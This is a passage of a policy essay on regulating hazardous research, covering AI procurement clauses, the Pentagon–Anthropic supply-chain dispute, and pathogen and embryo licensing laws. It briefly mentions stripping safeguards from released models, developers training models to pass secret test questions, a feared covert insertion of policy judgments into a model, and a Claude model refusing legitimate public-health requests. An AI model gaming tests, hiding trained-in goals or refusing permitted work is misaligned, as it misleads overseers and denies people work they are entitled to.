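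Much federal lending that helps AI goes to other industries. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft had agreed to buy. A safety condition in that loan would have bound Constellation, but not Microsoft unless it had signed a separate agreement. For the same reason, Louisiana's agreement did not bind the prison officers in *Landor*.

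### Why a small reach may still be useful

The cost of research is a poor measure of how much harm it can do. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but one graduate student with a modest amount of computing may be able to find a way to strip the safeguards from a model that someone else has released. If the student publishes the method, anyone can use it. Grant conditions cover much of this inexpensive, open work and can require a review before it starts.

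Grant conditions can also set a standard that others adopt, as the NIH Guidelines did for Cambridge and the early biotechnology companies. Stanford's review shows signs of doing the same. Several large technology companies were using it as a model by 2023, according to Stanford University (2023). But an AI developer that copies Stanford's process can drop it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

Grant conditions would also train reviewers. After a few years, NSF would have panelists who had read hundreds of AI proposals and seen which safeguards researchers kept to, and a later licensing agency could hire them. Their experience would be most useful for judging misuse of published tools. A reviewer who had spent years checking tutoring software for bias would still have much to learn before deciding whether a company could safely train its next frontier model.

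## Review requirements in government purchasing contracts

Frontier AI developers can manage without federal research grants, but the largest ones all want federal customers. A government buyer can favor suppliers that submit their models for testing, refuse to buy from the others, and end the contract of a supplier that breaks its promises. In early 2026 the Pentagon put this kind of pressure on Anthropic to seek fewer limits on the military's use of AI, not a safety review.

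### How a preference becomes a duty

An agency buying an AI system can use its solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid, to encourage or require testing by government experts for dangerous capabilities. If the solicitation lists this testing as an evaluation factor, a company without it can still bid but will get a lower score. A few points can decide a close competition, so bidders have a reason to volunteer for testing. In its next solicitation, the agency can make testing a minimum requirement and reject every bid that lacks it.

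After the award, a clause in the contract can turn a single test into a continuing duty, such as submitting each new version of the model. The contractor is often a consultancy or cloud company that uses someone else's model. A flow-down term requires the contractor to impose the same duty on its subcontractors or suppliers, so a developer that has never dealt with the agency may have to accept testing to keep its customer. The contractor may also have to certify that it has complied, which exposes it to liability under the False Claims Act if the certification is knowingly false.

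If the contractor breaches the clause, the agency can terminate the contract, and other agencies may count the breach against the contractor when it next bids. The government can also end most contracts for its own convenience, even without a breach, if it pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping.

### Tillipman's three pathways

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, applied this reasoning to a June 2026 executive order that invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Tillipman's *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) argues that purchasing can still make the program compulsory for companies that want federal business, and describes three ways this could happen.

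Congress can write the requirement into a purchasing statute. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products were accessible, and other large buyers began to ask for the same documents, even though the law does not regulate private sales. Many vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than two versions. Safety testing might spread the same way, because AI developers sell much the same models to everyone. But they can make separate government versions, as Anthropic did with its Claude Gov models for national security agencies.

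The executive branch can also act formally without a new statute. The president signs an order, the White House budget office turns it into guidance, and agencies write the guidance into regulations and contracts. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began as guidance on how agencies should approve the security of cloud services. It soon became a practical requirement for selling those services to the government, and Congress later put it into law. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) grew out of a 2010 order on protecting sensitive but unclassified information. Defense contracts can now require a supplier to hold a particular certification level.

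The US government has already used contract terms to set AI requirements on a subject other than research review. A 2025 order against "woke AI" led to budget office guidance, and the Energy Department then wrote a clause that binds subcontractors at every tier. The department treats compliance as material to payment and warns that it may terminate contracts for noncompliance.

The third pathway is informal bargaining, without a statute, regulation or government-wide clause. An agency can give bidders credit for government testing in a single competition, or a contracting officer can consider such testing when deciding whether a bidder is reliable enough to hold a contract. A large contractor may also ask its suppliers for government testing. This pathway is the quickest and the hardest for outsiders to track.

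Tillipman expects preferences to become requirements, as they did with FedRAMP and CMMC. But both of those programs survived, and preferences that agencies later dropped would be less well known. CMMC also took more than a decade to develop from the 2010 order, and industry objections narrowed it during that time. Both programs protect the government's own information, so a duty to let officials examine a company's unreleased research would go considerably further.

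### How far the Procurement Act goes

A president who wants one rule for all federal contracts usually relies on the Procurement Act of 1949. Courts require the president to show that the rule has a reasonably close link to economical and efficient purchasing.

The leading case also involved a voluntary standard. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter asked companies to limit wage and price increases, and made those that refused ineligible for contracts worth more than $5 million. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the policy because lower prices would probably save the government money. It added that its ruling did not give the president unlimited authority.

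In 1981 another appeals court refused to apply the government's affirmative action rules for contractors to Liberty Mutual, which sold workers' compensation insurance to companies with federal contracts. The court considered the link between the insurer's hiring and the cost of federal purchases too weak. A developer whose model reaches an agency through several other companies could make a similar argument against a flow-down term.

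The COVID-19 vaccine mandate was a much harder test of the act. In September 2021 President Joe Biden ordered agencies to add a clause that in practice required contractors' employees to get vaccinated, including many who did not work on a federal contract but shared a workplace with people who did. The administration argued that vaccinated employees would miss less work, which would keep projects on schedule and reduce costs.

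Three appeals courts ruled against the mandate, in cases brought mainly by states that held federal contracts. In August 2022 the Eleventh Circuit found no clear sign that Congress had given the president this power. That December the Fifth Circuit relied on the major questions doctrine, the rule that the executive branch needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political importance. In January 2023 the Sixth Circuit held that the act lets a president make the government's own purchasing efficient, but not manage the health of a contractor's workforce.

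The Ninth Circuit disagreed in April 2023, finding the link to efficiency close enough and holding that the major questions doctrine does not restrict the president. Biden withdrew the mandate the next month, and the court later vacated its decision because the dispute was over. The Supreme Court never settled the disagreement. Appeals courts have since also split over a $15 minimum wage for contractors' employees, a requirement more obviously connected to what the government pays.

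A rule that agencies must test the AI models they buy would probably survive under any of these approaches, since a buyer has good reason to inspect a product. A rule that suppliers must submit all their research for review looks more like the vaccine mandate, because it would cover people and projects with no direct part in the contract. An agency might avoid the dispute over presidential power by writing the term itself, but federal law lets an agency restrict competition only as far as its needs require. A company shut out by the term could file a bid protest.

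### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs standing contracts that other agencies use to buy ordinary goods and services. On March 6, 2026, it released a draft clause for those contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Contractors objected, and GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported later that month that GSA had postponed the clause. GSA released a revised version on June 17.

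The revision focuses on government data that passes through large language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that it adds protections for contractors. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026), it also extends duties further down the supply chain, to developers that may have no part in the main contract.

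| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | All purchases of AI capabilities | Contracts under which a language model processes government data, with exceptions such as models embedded in common commercial products |
| Government's right to use the system | Any lawful purpose; no refusals based on the vendor's discretionary policies | A narrower license |
| Suppliers | The contractor answers for the AI provider's compliance | The contractor must pass on the relevant duties to developers, operators, integrators and service providers |
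| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Screening based on the risk of foreign control |
| Documents | Whatever the government needs to check compliance and assess risks | Exemption for trade secrets |
| Termination | Contractor may owe the cost of removing the system | A cap on that cost, with notice and a chance to fix the problem first |

PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower license but called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers that publish their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Anyone can download such a model, so a contractor may have no agreement with the developer that it could add new terms to.

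The comment period closed on August 3. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) left open whether the agency would then start a formal rulemaking or issue a deviation, a quicker way to depart from the standard purchasing rules. As of early December 2026, GSA appears to have done neither, so the clause remains a proposal.

### Terms that would review the developer's research

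Most of the March draft concerns how the government uses an AI system and what happens to its data, but a few terms come closer to research review. The government could test the system at any time with its own benchmarks, including for safety. After identifying a change that materially weakened the safety guardrails, the contractor would have seven days to report it. The contractor would also have to make a reasonable effort to give the agency at least 30 days to evaluate a major new version before withdrawing the old one.

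These terms could help an agency discover that a product had become less safe, but the agency would not learn much from them about research. The testing right covers the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so a developer could train a much more capable model and let its own staff use it for months with no duty to mention it.

To review that research, the government would need a clause that covered models it was not buying. For example, a company that sold any model to an agency might have to notify the agency before using more than a set amount of computing power to train another. The company's staff could not use the new model widely until government examiners had tested it and given their decision. One purchase could then bring all of a developer's frontier research under review, much as one NIH grant brings all of a university's recombinant DNA work under the NIH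 Guidelines.

The agency could defend such a review requirement by arguing that it is buying a service that depends on the developer's later models, and that an accident with one of them could interrupt that service. This argument is reasonable for the next version of a product the agency already uses, but weaker for an experiment that may never become a product, although some of the most dangerous work might be of that kind.

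### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The military has used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract. It could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

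In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

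On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3.

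The Pentagon relied on a 2010 law and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, both of which allow it to exclude suppliers whose products might endanger its systems. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's use of the 2010 law in a federal district court in California and its use of the 2018 act in the D.C. Circuit.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The 2010 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that definition. The government's only explanation was a four-page memorandum warning that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model after delivery. The day after Hegseth signed the designation,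 the official who wrote the memorandum told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing the government, and that they had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business. The Pentagon could still lawfully end its contracts with the company and choose another supplier.

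The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act, and on September 25 it upheld it 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the act or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a supplier able to withhold, alter or set conditions on a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Lin found that Anthropic could not interfere with a model already in use, which answers part of this argument. The Pentagon also worried that Anthropic might secretly train its own policy judgments into a future model. That is harder to rule out, although the Pentagon tests each new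 model before using it.

CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure what might get them excluded. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its interpretation when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

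On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It warned in its petition that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, but the court appears not to have announced a decision by early December.

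For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. The wider ban on doing business with Anthropic has no legal force. Even before the August ruling, government lawyers conceded that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

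The Pentagon announced Anthropic's exclusion seven weeks after adopting the contract term, whereas the government took about six years to debar EcoHealth Alliance after the disputed virus experiments. But Anthropic appears not to have given up its two restrictions. A developer that refused a research review could likewise lose its government customers and still continue the research.

### What gives the buyer power

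The contract itself is small for a leading developer. OpenAI received a Pentagon award with the same $200 million ceiling in June 2025, and Fortune reported in December 2026 that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion. The calculation is:

- the whole ceiling in one year: $200 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.4 percent of revenue;
- the ceiling spread over two years, as in Anthropic's agreement: $100 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.2 percent.

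A contract ceiling is also only the most the government might spend. If that money were all a developer stood to lose, it could refuse almost any burdensome term.

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the contract's maximum average annual revenue. Anthropic made the estimate while seeking a court order, but some evidence supported it. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

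Most of the buyer's power therefore comes from its influence over other customers. A contractor that uses Claude throughout its business may find it simpler to drop the model than to keep it out of Pentagon projects. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The government also has powers that no private customer has. It grants the security clearances needed for classified work, and in June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models.

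Competition between developers helps the government too. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. But the government also needs the best models. While the government was defending the designation in court, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it. If all the leading developers refused the same research review, agencies would have to buy less capable systems or drop the demand.

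### Secret standards and weaker safeguards

Tillipman objects that government by contract can be very hard to see. Under the June order, the NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order gives companies no right to see the full assessment or to challenge the result. A company that lost a contract could protest the published terms of the competition, but might never learn how the government had judged its model.

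Some secrecy is necessary, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them. That does not justify hiding the standard itself or denying companies an appeal. Tillipman would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, responsible for a public standard and keep only the details of threats classified. Accredited private testers could do much of the testing. But soon after the president signed the order, officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its assessments.

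GSA has shown that purchasing rules can be more open. It published both drafts of its clause and made substantial changes in response to comments. But those comments came largely from companies that would have to follow the rules. People who might be harmed by an unsafe model had less reason to read a notice about acquisition regulations. Hegseth's instruction on "any lawful use", by contrast, was an internal order that needed no public comment.

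Contract terms can also weaken safeguards. The March draft would have barred AI systems from refusing requests on the basis of a vendor's discretionary policies, although it did not require the vendor to retrain its model. Such a term can be reasonable, since a public health agency may need answers that a company would sensibly withhold from the general public. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version of Claude that refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

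But the same term could remove a safeguard that the developer had added because its model was unreliable. The draft clause would have limited safeguards while also requiring contractors to report weakened guardrails. A later administration could strengthen either part without asking Congress. A purchasing statute like Section 508 would be harder to reverse, though Congress could also use one to loosen safeguards.

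Research review is also harder when the reviewer is a powerful customer. Reviewers depend on developers to report problems candidly, even in models the government is eager to use. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the September decision could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. Such a developer might still tell its government reviewers about a dangerous result, but it would have less reason to warn anyone else.

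## Licensing laws for hazardous research

A licensing statute can bind a laboratory that has never applied for a federal grant or contract. The United States has one such law for a short list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and another for testing drugs on people. Britain has one for every research project that uses a human embryo. In each case the legislature had to decide what should bring a laboratory under the law, and how much officials should learn about an experiment before allowing it.

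### The select agent program

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial collection. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over the false statements in his order. Congress responded in 1996 with controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens, but laboratories that already had such pathogens did not have to report them. After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession and use in a law that President George W. Bush signed in June 2002. The government issued the first detailed rules that December in the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002).

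The main provisions are in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*. The Department of Health and Human Services must list the agents and toxins that could severely threaten public health, taking into account how they spread and whether treatments exist. The Agriculture Department keeps a similar list for animals and plants. The two departments jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers 63 agents and toxins, according to a program fact sheet.

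Anyone who wants to hold, use or transfer a select agent must register and show a lawful purpose, whoever is paying for the work. The laboratory gives the government the name of each person who needs access, and the Justice Department checks them against criminal, immigration and national security databases at least every five years. The law excludes several groups, including fugitives and people convicted of serious crimes. People who are turned down can ask HHS to reconsider, but HHS may rely on security information that it does not show them.

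A hospital laboratory that finds a listed agent in a patient's sample does not have to register if it reports the finding and transfers or destroys the sample as the rules require. HHS can also exempt a laboratory for 30 days during an outbreak and extend the exemption once.

The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions in 2024. About 50 of them (22 percent) were commercial or private organizations, which had the same duties as the universities. The program carried out 196 inspections that year and denied access to 18 people.

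A registered laboratory has to describe its planned work, but officials mainly check whether it can contain the agent and keep it from unauthorized people. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricted experiments* (2005) lists three kinds of experiment that need separate approval: some work on drug resistance, some work on highly lethal toxins, and the creation of hybrids between the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. The applicant submits a written request with scientific evidence, and HHS replies in writing. HHS can attach conditions to its approval and later withdraw it. A private company therefore faces review of the research itself for these experiments, but for very few others.

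An institution that breaks the rules can face a civil penalty of up to $500,000 and an individual up to $250,000, before adjustment for inflation. Knowingly holding a listed agent without registration is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Unlike the loss of a grant, these penalties also affect people who do not seek federal funding.

### Texas A&M University

In February 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while cleaning equipment. The bacterium was on the select agent list, so the university had to report the infection immediately, but it did not do so until April 2007, after a watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, had asked for its records. The group then found that the university had also not reported signs that other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

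On June 30, 2007, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs HHS's part of the select agent program, suspended all of Texas A&M University's work with select agents. CDC investigators found missing vials, people working without the required approval and experiments the university had no permission to do. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest penalty in the program's history.

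The suspension, like the one at Johns Hopkins in 2001, stopped many projects unrelated to the accident. But the CDC's power did not depend on the university's grants, so it could have given a private company the same order.

The agency might not have found out, however, if the institution had been a private company. The Sunshine Project relied on a Texas law that opens the records of public institutions but not those of companies. The federal statute makes outside scrutiny harder still, because it exempts the names of registered laboratories, the agents they hold and their accident reports from freedom-of-information requests.

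The program suspended or revoked no registrations in 2024. It received 273 reports of possible releases, none of which caused illness or spread outside a laboratory. This suggests that most registered laboratories follow the rules, although the main evidence is the laboratories' own reports and the program's judgment of them.

### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a green hose coming out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found laboratory equipment, medical freezers, mice and thousands of vials, Newsweek reported. *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (Howell, 2026) says the CDC identified at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV and the microbes that cause tuberculosis and the deadliest form of malaria. None of those three is a select agent. One freezer was labeled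 "Ebola", which is a select agent, but the CDC reported no evidence that the laboratory had any select agents.

In November 2023 the House Select Committee on the CCP published a report on gaps in federal law that criticized the CDC for not testing the vials. The CDC strongly disputed the criticism and said it could not investigate the site or seize samples on its own authority. The statute partly supports the CDC's position, since it allows officials to inspect people who are subject to the select agent rules, and a laboratory with no listed agent is not subject to them. However, nobody can be sure whether an unknown laboratory holds a listed agent until someone inspects it.

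According to the Office of Rep. Jim Costa, Reedley acted under a decades-old city ordinance and without federal funds. The city and county then had to fight a $30 million lawsuit over the materials they had destroyed, but a court eventually dismissed the suit.

Jia Bei Zhu, who ran the laboratory, sold more than a million COVID-19 tests under false claims about where they came from and whether they worked. In 2026 a jury convicted him on 12 counts, all for fraud, selling misbranded medical devices or lying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and none for possessing pathogens. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator* adds that federal agencies traced the pathogens and animals to a failed attempt to make the tests, and concluded that neither had posed a risk to humans. Zhu's lawyers have asked for a new trial, and KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man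 Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) gives December 14, 2026, as the new sentencing date.

Howell speculates that Zhu's laboratories, including a suspected second one in a Las Vegas house, might have been test sites for biological weapons, but concedes that Zhu may be just an opportunistic criminal. The agencies' conclusion makes the criminal explanation more likely. The Reedley case is better evidence that officials didn't know what private laboratories existed than that those laboratories were dangerous. Officials had no list of them to check, and discovered this one only because of a garden hose.

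According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the select agent program is the only part of federal laboratory safety oversight with enforceable legal penalties. In 2013 government auditors found no national standards even for designing and running high-containment laboratories. The company in the influenza example could alter its seasonal virus without a federal license for the same reason Zhu could keep tuberculosis in a refrigerator. Howell would expand the range of pathogens that laboratories must report acquiring, perhaps to a new agency modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

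Listed agents have also been discovered in unregistered laboratories at least 100 times since 2003, according to a federal notice described in Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026). Often a scientist had left without handing over a collection, or an old label used a name that nobody recognized. The CDC has proposed a standard form for reporting these discoveries.

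### Horsepox and Canada's pathogen law

Canada licenses many more laboratories than the United States does. Its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, passed in 2009 and fully in force since December 2015, requires a license to work with almost any microbe that causes human disease, including seasonal influenza. The act covers companies as well as universities and hospitals. Institutions that do research must also give the government a plan for overseeing it, including how they will handle work that someone could misuse.

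A Canadian license usually covers a group of pathogens at particular premises, so the holder doesn't need a new license for each experiment. By 2016 David Evans's group at the University of Alberta had reconstructed horsepox, a virus that apparently no longer exists in nature. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a US company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, funded the work. Horsepox is not known to be a serious threat to people, but it is related to the smallpox virus, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. Critics feared the project would help someone bring smallpox back.

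Evans told the relevant Canadian authorities about the work and sought their approval, and they did not stop him. A World Health Organization committee that discussed the project in November 2016 noted that the authorities might not have fully understood its significance. The authorities had to consider whether the laboratory could handle the virus safely, but Canadian law did not require a licensing official to decide whether anyone should recreate it.

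The journal *PLOS ONE* sent the manuscript to its committee on research open to misuse. The committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the journal published the paper in January 2018. Supporters pointed to the possible vaccine and argued that scientists already knew such a reconstruction was feasible. Critics answered that smallpox vaccines already existed. The committee could have refused to publish the paper, but by then the virus had been in Evans's laboratory for more than a year.

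US law would not have controlled the work any better, because horsepox is not a select agent. The July 2026 policy on pathogen research lists recreating an extinct agent among its outcomes of concern, but it only bars federal funding for such work.

### Why drug trials need permission

A US company may not ship an unapproved drug across state lines for use in people. The law makes an exception for research if the company sends FDA an application with its laboratory and animal results, an account of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trial. The trial can start after 30 days unless FDA orders a clinical hold. A review board must also approve the trial and keep checking it. FDA can stop an ongoing trial, bar a researcher from testing drugs or refuse to consider the data.

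These duties apply even to sponsors without federal funding, because the use of an unapproved drug triggers them. They can also apply to scientists who are not trying to develop a product. The Johns Hopkins study that killed Ellen Roche used hexamethonium only to study the lungs, but FDA concluded that the lead researcher should have applied for permission.

FDA also has a great advantage over most reviewers because companies need its approval again before they can sell the drug. A company that conceals a bad trial result risks losing the product it has spent years developing.

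The same trigger limits what FDA reviews. If the influenza company developed a vaccine, it would need FDA's permission for the first trial in people, but not for the earlier experiment in which it altered a virus, possibly making it more dangerous. Facebook's study of users' emotions involved no drug or medical device, so FDA had no role in it.

### Embryo research in the United States

Since 1996 Congress has attached a condition, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, to HHS's yearly budget. It bars the department from funding the creation of human embryos for research, or research that destroys embryos or exposes them to serious risk. Federal law does not restrict most privately funded embryo research, and state policies differ. South Dakota bans research that destroys embryos, while California's voters approved $3 billion in 2004 for stem cell research, including work with embryos.

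In 2017 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group at Oregon Health & Science University reported that it had corrected a disease-causing gene in human embryos. The university, foundations and foreign research institutes funded the work. University committees reviewed the project, but no federal office had to approve it. Because Congress had refused to fund such research, it could not attach funding conditions to it. The 2026 ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research has the same drawback.

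Since December 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications for trials that attempt to start a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo. The bar is written as a limit on how the FDA spends its budget, but it in effect bans private clinics from running these trials too, because they need the FDA's permission.

John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, and his team replaced the faulty mitochondria (tiny structures that power cells) in a patient's egg with a donor's and transferred the embryo in Mexico. A boy was born in April 2016. The next year, the FDA warned Zhang that it could not permit the procedure in the United States. Britain had legalized a similar treatment in 2015 under a licensing system, and in July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born through it.

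### A British license from application to penalty

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 makes it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a license from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Doctors and embryo researchers may sit on the HFEA but cannot form a majority. The HFEA does not fund the projects it reviews.

In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, asked the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) for permission to edit genes in embryos that couples had donated after fertility treatment. She already had a license for embryo research, but it did not cover gene editing. Her team wanted to find out which genes a healthy embryo needs in its first seven days, partly to understand why some pregnancies fail.

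The HFEA has outside experts assess each proposal, and its inspectors check the laboratory's premises, staff, records and consent forms. A license committee then decides whether the project serves one of the purposes in the act, such as treating infertility or understanding miscarriage, and whether it needs human embryos. If the research could be done with animal embryos, the committee must refuse the license.

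The committee considered Niakan's application on January 14, 2016, and the HFEA announced its approval on February 1, less than five months after the request. It required a separate research ethics committee to approve the gene editing before the work could begin. Niakan's team published its first results in September 2017.

In the United Kingdom, licenses for research on human embryos last up to three years, and inspectors can return during that time to check that the laboratory can account for its embryos. If a team breaks a condition, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority can suspend or revoke its license. Using embryos without a license carries up to two years in prison. Keeping an embryo beyond 14 days, or implanting an edited one in a woman, carries up to ten years.

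| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Research with public money | HHS may not fund it; some states do | Allowed with a license |
| Research with private money | Allowed unless state law forbids it | Allowed with the same license |
| Time limit for keeping an embryo | No federal limit; some states set one | 14 days |
| Starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo | FDA may not consider the application | A crime |

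Britain can review embryo research this closely because the field is small and scientists know when they are using an embryo. Virologists can't always tell in advance whether an experiment will produce a more dangerous virus. They also run far more experiments, most of them routine.

### What a statute costs

Licensing laws are slow to pass. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization was born in Britain in 1978, a government committee recommended licensing embryo research in 1984, and Parliament passed a licensing law in 1990. Canada took more than six years to bring its pathogen law fully into force. The US Congress legislated quickly in 2002, but only after a deadly attack. Its recombinant DNA bills of 1977 failed as fear of the technique faded.

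A law can also fall behind the science. HHS must review the select agent list at least every two years, but officials took until January 2024 to formally propose changes they had first raised in 2020 (Federal Register, 2024). They can move faster when they have to, though even then the government added the SARS and COVID-19 hybrids to the restricted experiments only in November 2021, almost two years into the pandemic.

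Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 defined an embryo as the product of fertilization, which cloning does not involve. In November 2001 a judge ruled that the act therefore did not cover cloned embryos, and within weeks Parliament passed an emergency law to stop anyone from implanting one. Higher courts later decided that the act had always covered them. Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that resemble embryos, and in 2024 British researchers adopted a voluntary code for this work because the act did not clearly apply.

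The burden on laboratories is harder to measure. M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University estimated in 2010 that the federal cost per paper of research on anthrax and Ebola had risen two- to fivefold after the new US laws. Some of that increase may have had other causes, since funding grew enormously after the anthrax letters and newcomers to the field had to build and staff laboratories before they could publish.

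The government's own estimate of the paperwork is modest. According to Learn Laws, the CDC now puts it at 8,919 hours a year, up by 5,416 from the last estimate, partly because officials had previously counted too little. If the 230 registered institutions did all of it, the calculation would be:

- 8,919 hours ÷ 230 institutions = about 39 hours each per year.

That leaves out the cost of secure rooms, equipment and specialist staff. A large university can spread these costs over many projects, but a small company with one project cannot, and may drop the research or sell the idea to a bigger firm. The biosafety specialists whom Gillum and colleagues studied also complained about unfunded work under the 2024 grant policy, so part of the burden comes from review itself. They added that the policy's unclear legal standing made it harder to apply, a problem that a statute would largely avoid.

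Licensing offices also depend on government funding, which lapsed for both HHS and the Agriculture Department in 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2026). A long lapse could delay permission for work that is illegal without it.

Legislators can limit the burden by covering few laboratories or by requiring little of each one. Britain examines every project in a small field, while Canada covers thousands of ordinary laboratories but rarely examines individual experiments. For research on dangerous pathogens, it seems best to combine the two by requiring a simple registration from everyone and a project license for the few experiments that could start an epidemic. This system would have brought both the Reedley laboratory and the horsepox project under the law, but it would still depend on scientists to recognize which experiments need a license. It could not make someone like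 Zhu register, although it would give officials a clear reason to act once they found him.

### A license for dangerous data

Some biosecurity researchers want a law that binds every scientist who produces certain information about viruses. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) worry that AI models trained on such data could help design pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. They sort biological data into five levels. The lowest, which contains the vast majority of the data, would have no restrictions. The highest contains measurements of changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity. The rules would apply only to new data, and officials would lift them for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

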